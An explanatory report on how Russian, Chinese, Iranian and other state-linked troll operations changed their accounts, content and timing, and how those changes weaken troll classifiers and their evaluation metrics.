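# How state-linked troll operations adapt to avoid detection, and what this does to troll classifiers

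## What troll operations are and what a detector has to decide

An influence operation is an organised, covert effort to shape public opinion. Governments, or organisations close to them, run many such operations on social media, usually through troll accounts. A troll account is a fake or deceptive account, normally run by a person and sometimes partly automated. Alizadeh, Buntain and colleagues reported in *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?* (2020) that 96 online political operations had targeted at least 30 countries between 2013 and 2019.

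Social media companies look for these accounts and remove them. A campaign is a set of accounts that a company removes and attributes together. Companies have published the accounts and posts from some campaigns as takedown archives, and researchers train programs on these archives to find more accounts of the same kind. This is difficult because the operator, meaning whoever runs an operation and decides its tactics, can change those tactics at any time, and new operators keep appearing.

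### Trolls, troll farms and bots

A troll farm is an organisation that pays people to run troll accounts; the best-known is the Internet Research Agency in St. Petersburg. The staff write under invented identities, or personas, that suit the audience. *Who Let The Trolls Out?* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018), a study of 10 million posts by Russian and Iranian trolls, found accounts posing as news outlets, journalists and, among the Russian accounts, Trump supporters.

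The way a troll farm organises its work leaves traces. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, an operation that relies on volume to shift a conversation needs many fairly low-skilled workers. These workers often come from outside the target country, so they need training in what a normal post looks like, and their managers probably measure their output against a standard. Training and measurement both make the posts more alike. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion from the economics of hired labour in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*. The organiser wants the accounts to pass as a crowd of independent citizens, but cannot easily check how much effort went into each persona. Workers who want to get through the shift therefore copy text from one account to another and post mainly during office hours. An organiser who pays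 for close supervision should get more careful work, so some operations may leave fewer of these traces.

A bot is an automated account. Twitter insisted on this narrow meaning in *bot or not*, a 2020 company post, because people had begun to use the word for anonymous users, accounts with automatically generated names, and political opponents. Many bots are harmless, such as those that answer customers' questions about an order.

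Many real accounts are partly run by people and partly automated. *TexTrolls* (Ghanem, Buscaldi and Rosso, 2019) repeats an earlier description of Russian trolls as "software-assisted human workers". *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) found that trolls on Reddit posted again within a minute 25.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% for ordinary users, which may be a sign of scripted posting. Other operations rely much more on automation. The US Justice Department (2024) announced a search of 968 social media accounts that Russian actors had used for what it called an AI-enhanced bot farm.

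Generative AI has made it harder to distinguish human-run accounts from automated ones. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes a scale of AI use that starts with people using models to write, translate or vary their messages. At the next level, people direct sets of synthetic personas, each with its own identity. At the highest level, swarms of AI agents plan and adapt with little human direction, though nobody has yet shown that such swarms are in wide use. For detection, an account's covert purpose therefore matters more than how much of its text a human writes.

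A program that looks for bots can easily miss a troll. Such programs usually examine public details like the account's name, stated location, hashtags and posting frequency. A paid worker who writes replies by hand, at a human pace and under a plausible name, may show no sign of automation. This gap is serious because, as Schoch and colleagues note, automated accounts make up only a small part of contemporary campaigns.

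The same programs also flag the wrong people. Twitter pointed out that someone who posts a hundred times a day about the Super Bowl may simply love football. The company had an interest in playing down its bot problem, but outside evidence supported it on this point. Most academic work on social bots relied on a tool called *Botometer*. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) examines hundreds of accounts that Botometer had flagged, and reports that nearly all belonged to real people and none was a social bot in the usual sense. Troll detectors that borrow their signals from bot detection can make the same mistake. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2021) criticises one earlier model because it would also pick out the helpful bots that moderators use on Reddit.

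### How a classifier reaches a decision

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort accounts, posts or groups into troll and ordinary. The label is the known answer for each example. A feature is a property the program can measure, such as the number of words in a post, the hour of posting or the share of an account's actions that are replies.

To build a detector, a researcher takes troll accounts from a takedown archive and adds ordinary accounts as controls. The researcher computes the same features for both groups, and a training procedure adjusts the weight of each feature until the trolls tend to get high scores and the controls low ones. The detector then scores new accounts using those weights and flags every account above a cutoff the researcher chooses.

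A single feature seldom distinguishes trolls from ordinary users. Both link to news sites, for instance. But Alizadeh and colleagues noticed that Russian trolls in 2016 tended to combine a link to local news with a mention of a national politician, such as Hillary Clinton, where an ordinary user might have named the mayor. A classifier can learn thousands of such combinations across millions of posts, but only from the trolls in its training data. In practice, accounts are labeled "troll" because a platform caught them, so the controls may include uncaught trolls labeled "ordinary".

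The builder also has to decide what to classify, such as single posts or whole accounts. Alizadeh and colleagues classified single posts. This helps track what an operation promotes from week to week, but a genuine user can repeat a troll's words in good faith. Schneider and colleagues classified whole accounts by the order in which each one started threads, commented and replied. Their data covered 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 known trolls. Classifying accounts suits platforms because they usually respond by suspending an account, but it requires some history of each account's activity.

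The third choice is to judge groups. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) does this on the premise that an orchestrated campaign shows up in how accounts act together. Schoch and colleagues build a coordination network by linking two accounts when both post the same message within a minute, then look for clusters of linked accounts. This method can reveal accounts that look unremarkable alone, but it misses trolls that work apart from the others. Genuine activists also coordinate, although their messages tend to spread more slowly and with more variation as people imitate their friends.

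Whatever unit a detector classifies, deciding whether it is troll or ordinary is a narrower question than deciding who is behind it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, trained models on the sequence and spacing of posts from four operations. Every model ranked the other operations' trolls above ordinary Twitter users, but none reliably distinguished its own operation from the others. Such a model can help screen accounts, but it cannot support a claim that a particular government runs them.

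### What a platform sees and an outsider does not

A social media company has evidence that the public cannot see. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, lists internet addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. If fifty accounts that claim to belong to Texans log in from the same few devices abroad, the company may not need to read their posts to identify them as trolls.

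Even so, these records do not always show who runs an account. Facebook (2018) explained that operators often work through commercial servers or computers they have broken into, so the owner of an internet address may be innocent. In July of that year, the company removed 32 pages and accounts without naming a culprit because it judged its technical evidence too weak for a firm attribution. It had found that a known Internet Research Agency account was an administrator of one of the pages, which strongly suggested a link to the agency, but it had also seen authentic political groups interact with the agency's material.

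Outside researchers work mostly from public posts, comments and timestamps. On some sites they can also see who follows whom, but Schneider and colleagues note that platforms increasingly restrict such data and that Reddit and TikTok often offer no clear follower network. Outsiders have the advantage of being able to follow an operation from one platform to another. DiResta describes how the platforms' view and the outsiders' view used to complement each other. Twitter removed accounts, shared the data, and let independent teams check its conclusions about what the network had done.

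That exchange has largely stopped. In August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 had posted on American AI and energy policy. It gave DiResta and other outsiders little way to find out what the rest had been doing. Without that information, researchers cannot confirm the labels or train classifiers on the accounts.

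### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 accounts and 20 of them are trolls. The 2% share comes from Ghanem and colleagues' dataset, which contains 2,023 trolls and 94,643 regular accounts. The true share on any platform is unknown. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Troll accounts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Ordinary accounts | 49 | 931 | 980 |
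| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real trolls that the detector flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary accounts that it wrongly flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are trolls, here 16 out of 65, or about 25%. About three out of four flagged accounts are therefore ordinary, even though the detector clears 95% of ordinary accounts. Precision falls further when trolls are rarer. With only 2 trolls in 1,000 accounts and the same recall and false positive rate, it would be about 3%.

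F1 combines precision and recall in a single number from 0 to 1. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so high recall cannot make up for poor precision. In the example, F1 is about 0.38.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here. The example detector scores 94.7%, while a program that never flags anybody scores 98%. Many papers therefore report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for trolls and the F1 for ordinary accounts. This is fairer but can still make a detector look better than it is. The example detector has a macro-F1 of about 0.67 because its excellent F1 on ordinary accounts (0.97) raises the average despite its poor F1 on trolls. The program that never flags anybody gets about 0.5, so a macro-F1 of 0.5 is close to the floor. Ghanem and colleagues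 report the same figure for that baseline on their own data.

Another common measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen troll gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary account; 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC measures the ranking but not the choice of cutoff, which is where a working detector may fail. Tian and Rizoiu's timing scores ranked trolls well on both Twitter and Reddit, but a cutoff they chose using Reddit data flagged 99% of ordinary Twitter accounts.

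### Why accuracy falls, and on whom

Drift is any change over time, whatever its cause, that makes new data less like the data a detector was trained on. Adaptation means only the changes that an operator makes in response to detection or removal. A detector can lose accuracy through drift even if no operator tried to evade it.

A troll classifier can become less accurate because ordinary users change what they talk about. If a national scandal leads them to mention national politicians alongside local news, that combination becomes less useful for identifying trolls than it was for Russian trolls in 2016, even if the trolls have changed nothing. Operators may also take up new goals. Zannettou and colleagues found that Iranian campaigns against France and Saudi Arabia coincided with events that affected Iran's relations with those countries. New targets bring new topics and hashtags, and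 a classifier that relied on the old ones will miss them. Some operators also react to detection. Facebook expected the Internet Research Agency to adapt after the company named it, and the accounts Facebook removed in July 2018 concealed their owners better than the agency's accounts had in 2016.

How to repair a detector depends on why its performance fell. If only the conversation has changed, fresh control accounts may be enough. If the operation has a new goal, the detector needs new examples of trolls. If the operator is watching for removals, it may change its behavior again as soon as the updated detector starts to work.

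Public data seldom show which of these has happened. Control accounts from the same months can reveal whether ordinary users changed too, but separating a new goal from deliberate evasion requires knowing what the operator knew and intended. In a Chinese Twitter archive, Tian and Rizoiu found that the share of an account's activity that fell in its six busiest hours of the day rose from 55% in the years up to 2017 to 99% in 2019. Accounts that stayed active throughout the change also tightened their hours, so new accounts cannot fully explain the rise. New staffing, new software, new instructions or a different level of activity could each have contributed. Zannettou and colleagues found a similarly ambiguous change, with fewer Russian trolls taking part in later campaigns than in the one against Ukraine. The operator might have become more efficient, or the American election might have required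 fewer people, but with better English.

The archives also contain only the accounts that platforms caught, so an operator who adapted well enough to avoid detection entirely would not appear in them.

Two failures matter most to anyone relying on a detector. It may miss later activity by an operator whose earlier accounts were in the training data. Researchers check for this with a forward-in-time test, training on earlier months and testing on later ones. It may also miss a different operator, so researchers use an unseen-campaign test, training on some campaigns and testing on one they left out. But one operator can run several campaigns. If the detector is trained on one Russian campaign and tested on another from the same troll farm, the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a new operator.

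Sometimes nobody can tell whether a classifier has missed a familiar operator or a new one. Facebook could not determine whether the July 2018 accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency with improved methods or to a separate group that had copied its published techniques. If a classifier trained on the agency's older accounts had missed these, it would have been unclear which kind of failure had occurred.

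## How Russian operations changed their accounts, content and timing

Russia's operations have the longest public record of any state's, from the Internet Research Agency's early accounts to fronts exposed in late 2026. Many of the changes over that period made accounts harder to detect, whether or not the operators intended that. The best evidence of intent comes from software and internal documents, which are public for only a few operations.

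### The first wave, 2014 to October 2017

Twitter's archive of the Internet Research Agency holds about nine million posts from some 3,800 accounts. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, studied nearly all of it shortly before Twitter released it in October 2018. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* divides the agency's work into a first wave, from 2014 to October 2017, and a second that began in November 2017.

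The first wave divided the work among different kinds of persona, and *Troll Factories* (Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, 2020) sorted the English-language accounts by role. "Right trolls" posed as conservative Trump supporters and "left trolls" as liberals, often Black activists. "News feeds" pretended to be local American news outlets and mostly posted real headlines. "Hashtag gamers" joined in Twitter word games, and "fearmongers" spread false reports of crises, such as a 2015 food-poisoning scare about Thanksgiving turkeys.

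Some accounts may never have posted. Zannettou and colleagues recovered posts from only 335 of the 944 accounts that Reddit had identified as Russian. They suspect that the others were used to vote posts up or down, although some may have had posts that were later deleted.

A classifier trained mainly on the partisan accounts may miss a news feed whose headlines are genuine, and a classifier that relies on posts has no data for an account that only votes. A classifier can therefore have high recall on the whole archive but poor recall on accounts in one role.

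The first wave left fairly obvious traces. About 75% of the Russian accounts on Reddit were created in a single burst in the first half of 2015. On Twitter, Zannettou and colleagues counted 57 new accounts in the two weeks before the Republican convention of July 2016. Profiles repeated the same appeals for attention, such as "follow me", which appeared in 6.4% of descriptions. The accounts posted throughout the day and slightly less on Sundays.

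Even within this wave, the trolls changed the languages they wrote in and the apps they posted from over the years. Twitter displayed the app publicly at the time. These changes made both signals less reliable, but a change of target is a likelier explanation than evasion, because an operation that turns from Ukraine to the United States needs different languages anyway.

Publicity alone did not stop the agency. Adrian Chen described its offices in *The Agency*, a 2015 article in the *New York Times Magazine*, but Twitter did not remove the agency's accounts in large numbers until the autumn of 2017.

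### The second wave, from November 2017

Twitter suspended more than 2,500 Russian troll accounts in late 2017, after Russian journalists exposed the operation's American work. According to DFRLab, the operation continued with over 1,000 newer accounts until mid-June 2018, when these too were exposed and taken offline.

The agency seems to have been building its second wave of accounts while it still had the old ones, so the wave was not purely a response to the suspensions. "Luisa Haynes", one of its most successful personas, dated from March 2017, about six months before the suspensions. Four other prominent accounts, two posing as conservatives and two as liberals, appeared between September 4 and 11, the month Twitter began its removals.

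The clearest change was that the trolls posted far less. They posted over 92,000 times in September 2017, or about 3,000 times a day, but only about 43,000 times in the whole second wave, or roughly 180 times a day. The second wave used more than 1,000 accounts, so each posted at most about 43 times on average in nearly eight months, though some posted far more than others. This left very little history for a classifier that judges whole accounts.

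DFRLab attributes the slowdown to the suspensions, which removed hundreds of accounts at once. If that is right, the volume fell because the operation lost accounts, not because it was trying to avoid detection. The agency may also have had other accounts that Twitter never found.

The new personas were mostly partisan activists. Some were Trump supporters, as in the first wave, but at least as much effort went into posing as members of the liberal "Resistance" to Trump. Three of the liberal accounts claimed to be African American women. "Luisa Haynes" had more than 50,000 followers, while "Marlboro Man", one of the more active conservative accounts, had fewer than 5,000. The liberal accounts also followed very large numbers of people, which suggests either that they had automated followers or that they and other activists followed each other back, as activists commonly do. Many genuine activists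 also follow very large numbers of people, so this is a poor signal by itself.

Personas on both sides stayed in character even when the subject was Russia. "Marlboro Man" hoped that the agency's staff would end up in Guantanamo, and a liberal persona complained that Trump had not imposed sanctions on Moscow. DFRLab thinks the complaint was probably meant to hide the account's origin. The agency could try to divide Americans without praising Russia, so a classifier that looked for pro-Kremlin opinions would have missed these accounts.

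The trolls also reacted quickly to events. In January 2018, after Trump used a vulgar word for African countries, one liberal account used a critical hashtag within 90 minutes of its launch. A conservative troll defended Trump about two and a half hours after a liberal one had attacked him. A coordination network that links accounts by matching messages would not connect these two, although the same organisation ran both.

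Other posts took much less effort because many second-wave accounts used IFTTT, an automation service, to post links to American websites. The text came directly from those sites, so it didn't contain the errors of a non-native writer. Operators still made such errors in posts they wrote themselves. For example, one account posing as an American conservative praised soldiers defending "our Motherland".

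Automated posting made language a weaker signal, but it left a different trace because so many accounts used the same service, IFTTT. DFRLab also thought it made the posts less engaging. It is unclear how common automated posting was. DFRLab counts over 290,000 IFTTT posts, "mostly in late 2017 and 2018", but the count for the whole second wave is only 43,000 posts. Either many of the IFTTT posts belong to the first wave or one of the counts is wrong.

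The evidence suggests, but only weakly, that the second wave was designed to avoid detection. Borrowing text hid bad English, but it also saved work, and liberal communities were an attractive target because they were angry. Researchers later found that Russian trolls had become harder to classify, whether or not this was intended.

### Work passed to other people, 2020 and 2021

By 2020 people linked to the agency were paying others to do some of the work. In March that year Facebook announced that it had removed 49 Facebook accounts, 69 pages and 85 Instagram accounts run from Ghana and Nigeria. It linked them to a Ghanaian non-governmental organisation and to people associated with past Internet Research Agency activity. Only some of the local staff knew whom they were working for. The accounts mainly addressed Americans and often posted about race.

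CNN, which investigated the operation, reported that managers told staff to post in the late afternoon and at night, when Americans would be online. St. Petersburg working hours, Russian internet addresses and the mistakes of Russian speakers would no longer have given these accounts away. The operation was still foreign, but the evidence it left pointed to West Africa. Outsourcing also creates new weaknesses, since an office full of local employees can attract notice and former staff can talk to reporters.

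A second scheme used freelancers. In September 2020 Facebook removed 13 accounts and two pages connected to Peace Data, a supposedly independent news site. Its editors were invented people with computer-generated faces, but many of its writers were real journalists who did not know about the Russian connection. They wrote under their own names, in their own style, and had real histories online. A text classifier could have found the operation only by flagging genuine writers' work. Facebook began its investigation after the FBI tipped it off about activity elsewhere on the internet.

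The agency had good reason to hide by then, because Facebook had removed 50 Instagram accounts with some links to it in October 2019. Facebook said the accounts' operators had consistently taken steps to conceal their identities and locations. This is evidence that they were trying to avoid detection just before the outsourcing, but it does not show that the outsourcing had the same purpose, because local workers may also have been cheaper and more fluent.

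The next disclosure, which Twitter published in December 2021, was much smaller. It covered a network of 16 accounts that Twitter linked to the agency's work in the Central African Republic. The network mixed fake accounts with real ones to introduce a pro-Russian view into the country's politics. A year earlier, Facebook had removed rival Russian and French networks that targeted the same country.

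Sixteen accounts are too few to train a reliable classifier, and they would have little effect on test results if pooled with the 3,800 accounts in the earlier archive. The network also included real people, so a classifier trained on data that label every account "troll" may learn to flag Central Africans who sincerely support Russia. Twitter gave no evidence that the network was kept small to avoid detection, and a campaign aimed at a small online public may not have needed more accounts.

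### The bot farm of 2022 to 2024

There is direct evidence of motive for the bot farm that American authorities disrupted in July 2024. The Justice Department said that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, developed it and that Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. The department searched 968 accounts and seized two internet domains, and X suspended the remaining accounts.

Risky Business News's *US takes down RT's Twitter bot farm* (2024) dates the network to early 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. The European Union banned RT's broadcasts in March 2022, which gave RT a reason to look for other ways to reach Western audiences. The ban could explain why RT wanted the accounts, but not how it built them.

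An advisory by American, Dutch and Canadian agencies, the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), describes the program behind the network. Meliorator generated personas in bulk, registered them on X and carried out actions on their behalf. The agencies found three types of account and state that the division of functions was meant "to avoid detection":

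- The most active accounts had complete profiles, with an AI-generated photograph, a location and a political leaning.
- Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked posts that were already circulating.
- The most convincing ones drew on personal data collected from the web, so their profiles showed no sign of AI generation. They gathered followers and repeated disinformation from other accounts.

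Each type evades a different detector. A program that recognises AI-generated faces could catch the first but not the third, and the second gives a text classifier almost nothing to analyse. The personas also mostly followed accounts with more than 100,000 followers and accounts that matched their stated interests. Millions of ordinary users do the same, so whom a persona followed was little help in identifying it.

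The program also weakened the private signals that let a platform notice, for example, that fifty accounts claiming to be in Texas are logging in from abroad. It connected each persona through an internet address that matched its claimed location, and it answered X's email verification automatically. The FBI lists both among the developers' methods of concealment.

Meliorator still left some traces. It changed the short description of itself that a browser sends to a website, but gave every persona the same one. The agencies recommend that platforms review accounts with browser descriptions already known to be suspicious. The accounts also copied one another's messages, which a coordination network could have detected. The software could answer private messages but generally didn't, because that would have required replies in real time.

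Automated accounts can post outside office hours, but the advisory does not report when these accounts posted, so it is unclear whether they did. As of June 2024, Meliorator worked only on X, but its code also mentioned Facebook and Instagram. A detector built only for X might soon have needed to cover other platforms.

### Doppelganger and other operations that came back

Doppelganger, a network named for its copies of real news sites, took a cruder approach and replaced whatever it lost. It began in spring 2022 with articles critical of Ukraine and of Western sanctions, and it spent about $105,000 on advertising. In September, Meta announced its first removal of the network, which covered 1,633 Facebook accounts, 703 pages and 29 Instagram accounts. They had promoted more than 60 websites, many of which imitated outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian*.

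Many of the accounts were poor fakes, and Meta's automated systems caught a good number before its investigators got involved. This did little to stop the campaign, and when Meta blocked the websites, the operators set up new ones. Meta later attributed the network to two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency, and in August 2023 called it the most persistent Russian operation it had removed since 2017.

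Disposable accounts weaken any signal that depends on history. A new account has few posts, few followers and no record of suspicious activity, and a list of known bad websites is out of date as soon as the operators register another. A classifier may eventually recognise nearly every Doppelganger account, but only after the accounts have delivered their links. Recall measured on the finished archive does not capture that delay.

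This case also offers direct evidence of intent. In September 2024 American prosecutors seized 32 of the network's domains and published some of the Social Design Agency's planning documents. In one, the planners proposed several layers of technical protection to keep anyone from finding a "Russian footprint". They wanted to hide Russia's role, which is a slightly different goal from keeping individual accounts alive. The continual replacement of accounts suggests that they expected to lose many of them.

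Doppelganger was still active a year later. Cybersecurity Help's *Pro-Russian networks exploit drone incursions to undermine EU support for Ukraine* summarises a report in which Google named it as one of three operations that exploited the flight of Russian drones into Poland in September 2025. A classifier trained on the network's 2022 posts would have had no examples about this subject.

Other operators have also returned after exposure. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company first reported in October 2024. A year later, the operators were trying to make material about Africa and the United Kingdom with OpenAI's models and had turned to other companies' AI tools to produce videos. The activity looked like the work of a marketing company. Because the operators used several companies' tools, no single AI company could see all of their work,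 but they may just have wanted better video.

### Wider targets and false fronts in 2026

For several years, most of Russia's influence effort went into the war in Ukraine. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), a June report from Google's threat intelligence group, described pro-Russian influence activity as turning "from a tool of war back into a global strategic asset". Operators could now use the new covert assets they had quickly built up during the war for other purposes. *Google says Russia shifts influence focus beyond Ukraine* (Mitchell, 2026) lists the United States, Europe, NATO, Africa and the Middle East among the targets.

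This looks like a change of goal rather than a reaction to detectors, but it still makes Ukrainian place names and battlefield news less useful as signals. SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026) mentions fake news sites and direct messages, which a classifier of public posts does not cover, and says that the campaigns often coincide with cyberattacks. That timing could be a signal, but it does not help in judging a single account from its public posts.

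Two cases in the second half of the year relied on false institutions. In August OpenAI exposed a pro-Russian operation that promoted the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute claimed at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts as affiliates, though none had heard of it. Much of its research appeared to be copied from elsewhere and credited to the wrong people. The operators used virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's restrictions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

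The second case went further because its front employed real people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, named a Russian operation in Latin America "Dark Clark". The name came from one of the operators' fake identities, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026). The operation's targets included Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru.

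The operation was built around the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that Russian operatives seem to have controlled the center through an invented person and hired local researchers who had "no idea" they were working for Russia. The staff apparently wrote much of what the center published in good faith. The operatives used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They also impersonated officials, planted stories in legitimate media and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

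These accounts give a troll classifier few signals to detect. An employee who shares an article from the center has a real name, real friends and a local accent, and posts during local hours. The employee is not deceiving anyone, so flagging the account as a troll would be a false accusation, even though the post served a Russian operation. The operation hid who controlled the center, and OpenAI could see signs of that control because the operatives used its chatbot.

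The evidence is mixed on whether the operators had given up on fake accounts because platforms kept finding them. They clearly hid Russia's role from their own employees. Their use of VPNs is weaker evidence of concealment, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia and anyone there would need one. Reach alone may explain why they preferred a front. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that false stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts.

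The method was also old, since Peace Data had used unwitting writers in much the same way six years earlier. OpenAI saw possible connections to an organisation that reportedly succeeded the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had financed the Internet Research Agency. The Burke Institute was exposed only about six weeks before Dark Clark, so its exposure is unlikely to have prompted Dark Clark's design.

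Part of another 2026 plan did not rely on social media accounts. RBC-Ukraine, citing leaked documents obtained by Bloomberg, describes a scheme to build imitations of Wikipedia to influence search results and AI models. One document mentions about 200,000 web pages for Germany alone. Journalists found three such sites, which their hosting provider later suspended. A detector of troll accounts would have missed these sites because they had no accounts for it to examine.

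Outsiders still look for simple signs of Russian activity, which can easily mislead them. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of the Russian company Yandex, widely shared posts claimed that Russian accounts in Western political communities had gone silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found that 1,022 accounts in communities around the German party AfD published 40,365 posts on the Sunday in question, only 4% fewer than a week before. Sunday totals had moved by as much as 38% in the previous 11 weeks. The chart behind many of the claims measured web crawlers, mainly those of Yandex's own search engine, rather than social media accounts.

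The result does not show that those communities were free of Russian trolls, because operators who work from several countries, or through local staff, might not have noticed the strikes. Carnegie Endowment's *Bots Without Borders* (2026) argues that Russia deliberately built its propaganda machine from replaceable parts, and that damage to its digital infrastructure has not weakened its influence. A sudden fall in the number of accounts a detector flags is similarly ambiguous, since the operator may have stopped or may have moved to people and places that the detector does not cover.

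### The changes side by side

| Operation | Accounts, content and timing | Exposed shortly before | Signal weakened | Evidence that evasion was the motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, 2014–2017 | Specialised personas; changing languages and apps; high volume all day | Press reports, but no mass removal | Language; posting app; any single profile of a "troll" | Weak: new audiences explain much of it |
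| Second wave, 2017–2018 | Partisan activists; borrowed headlines; about 180 posts a day | Over 2,500 accounts, late 2017 | Account history; language errors; pro-Russian opinions | Suggestive: DFRLab infers it from one persona's criticism of Trump over Russia |
| Outsourcing, 2020 | West African staff and freelance writers; posts timed for Americans | 50 Instagram accounts, October 2019 | Location; working hours; writing style | Circumstantial: cost and fluency also fit |
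| Central African Republic, 2021 | 16 accounts, some of them real; local politics; timing not reported | Russian and French networks, December 2020 | Size of the group; clean labels | None public |
| Bot farm, 2022–2024 | Three account types; automated actions; posting hours not reported | No earlier removal known; EU ban on RT, March 2022 | Internet address; profile details; accounts followed | Direct: software design described by the FBI |
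| Doppelganger, from 2022 | Disposable accounts; copied news sites; rapid replacement | Its own accounts and sites, repeatedly | Account history; lists of known websites | Direct for hiding Russia's role: planning documents |
| Wider targets, 2026 | Assets built during the war; US and European topics; some campaigns timed with cyberattacks | No single removal | Topics learned from the war in Ukraine | Weak: a new goal is more likely |
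| Dark Clark, 2026 | Front center with unwitting staff; original research and forged leaks; local working hours likely | Burke Institute, August 2026 | Nearly every signal from a single account | Partial: staff were deceived, but wider reach also fits |

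## How Chinese, Iranian, Saudi, Turkish and Venezuelan operations compare

Operators in other states have used many of the same tactics as Russia's, but in different proportions, so a signal that detects one country's trolls may miss another's. The public evidence on Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Venezuela comes mainly from Twitter's takedown archives and stops at the end of 2019. The evidence on China and Iran continues into late 2026, but the recent part consists mostly of companies' descriptions of what they removed, without the posts themselves.

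Two studies of the archives allow a direct comparison. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) followed ten campaigns day by day through 2018 and 2019. *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (Saeed, Ali and colleagues, 2024) looked for habits shared by 19 campaigns. It dates its data to 2018–2022, but every campaign it lists comes from a Twitter disclosure between October 2018 and November 2019, so its findings describe operations from before generative AI was widely available.

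The campaigns differed widely in how many tweets each account posted. Vargas and colleagues counted about 6,300 accounts and 37 million tweets in the Turkish campaign, or nearly 5,900 tweets per account. A Chinese campaign aimed at Hong Kong had 23,750 accounts but only 349,000 tweets, about 15 per account. A classifier that judges whole accounts therefore has far less material on the average Chinese troll than on the average Turkish one.

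### Where the accounts come from

Chinese operators buy some of their accounts. In April 2026 the research company Graphika was monitoring Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Chinese operation that floods many platforms with repetitive posts. Graphika's *#PuppetMaster* traces three of the 23 Facebook accounts in one Spamouflage network to a seller in Bangladesh. The three accounts' cover pictures still showed the seller's logo and Telegram address. A website linked to the seller offered new Facebook accounts at four for $0.25. Older accounts, probably hijacked from real people, cost up to $1.85 each.

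Three accounts are too few to show how Spamouflage gets most of its accounts, and other Chinese operators have created their own accounts. In 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security over a troll farm in Beijing. Zhang (2026) covers the charges in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, an overview for the Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government. Prosecutors said the officers had created thousands of personas, and that the group rewarded those who ran several without being detected.

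Private companies also do this work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users who probably worked for a Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

Hijacked accounts are especially hard to classify because their age, friends and early posts are genuine. If such an account ends up in a takedown archive, its owner's real posts are also labeled "troll", and a classifier trained on them learns to flag ordinary behavior.

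Iranian operators put far more work into far fewer identities in an operation that OpenAI exposed on October 8, 2026, together with Russia's Dark Clark. OpenAI named it "Bogus Bylines" after its seven invented journalists. Most of their biographies placed them in the United States, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), and the operators opened accounts for them on Facebook, Instagram, X and other networks. Seven personas are too few to train a classifier, and each had published work that made it look more like a real person.

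Little is known about how the Saudi, Turkish and Venezuelan operators got their accounts. Saeed and colleagues found one clue in a Saudi campaign, where accounts had shared posts such as "follow everyone that retweets this". The same posts appeared in Chinese and Ecuadorian campaigns. Such posts are typical of follower markets, services that use networks of accounts to sell followers. The operators may have bought followers there or bought accounts that had already been part of such a market.

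### What they post

The Turkish campaign targeted Turkey. Saudi operators ran one campaign aimed at Saudi Arabia and another about geopolitics. Domestic campaigns lack some of the signals that gave Russian trolls away, such as non-native grammar or working hours that don't match the claimed location, because the people running the accounts may be locals.

Spanish-language retweets in the Iranian and Venezuelan archives defended Syria's president against reports of a chemical attack, attacked the head of the Organization of American States and urged Venezuelans to take to the streets. Three Iranian campaigns shared both a message calling Shia Muslims infidels and messages praising them. Saeed and colleagues think the operators took both sides to stir up conflict, although an account might also repeat a hostile slogan to condemn it. Either way, a classifier built on the assumption that Iranian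 trolls express one consistent opinion would have missed some of these posts.

Many campaigns also padded their output with harmless material. The same stock advice appeared word for word in Chinese, Iranian, Russian and Saudi campaigns. One example was advice not to forget everything a friend had done right when the friend did something wrong. Padding makes an account look ordinary and lowers the share of its posts that are political. A classifier that classifies posts one at a time can't usefully flag these messages, because real people post them too.

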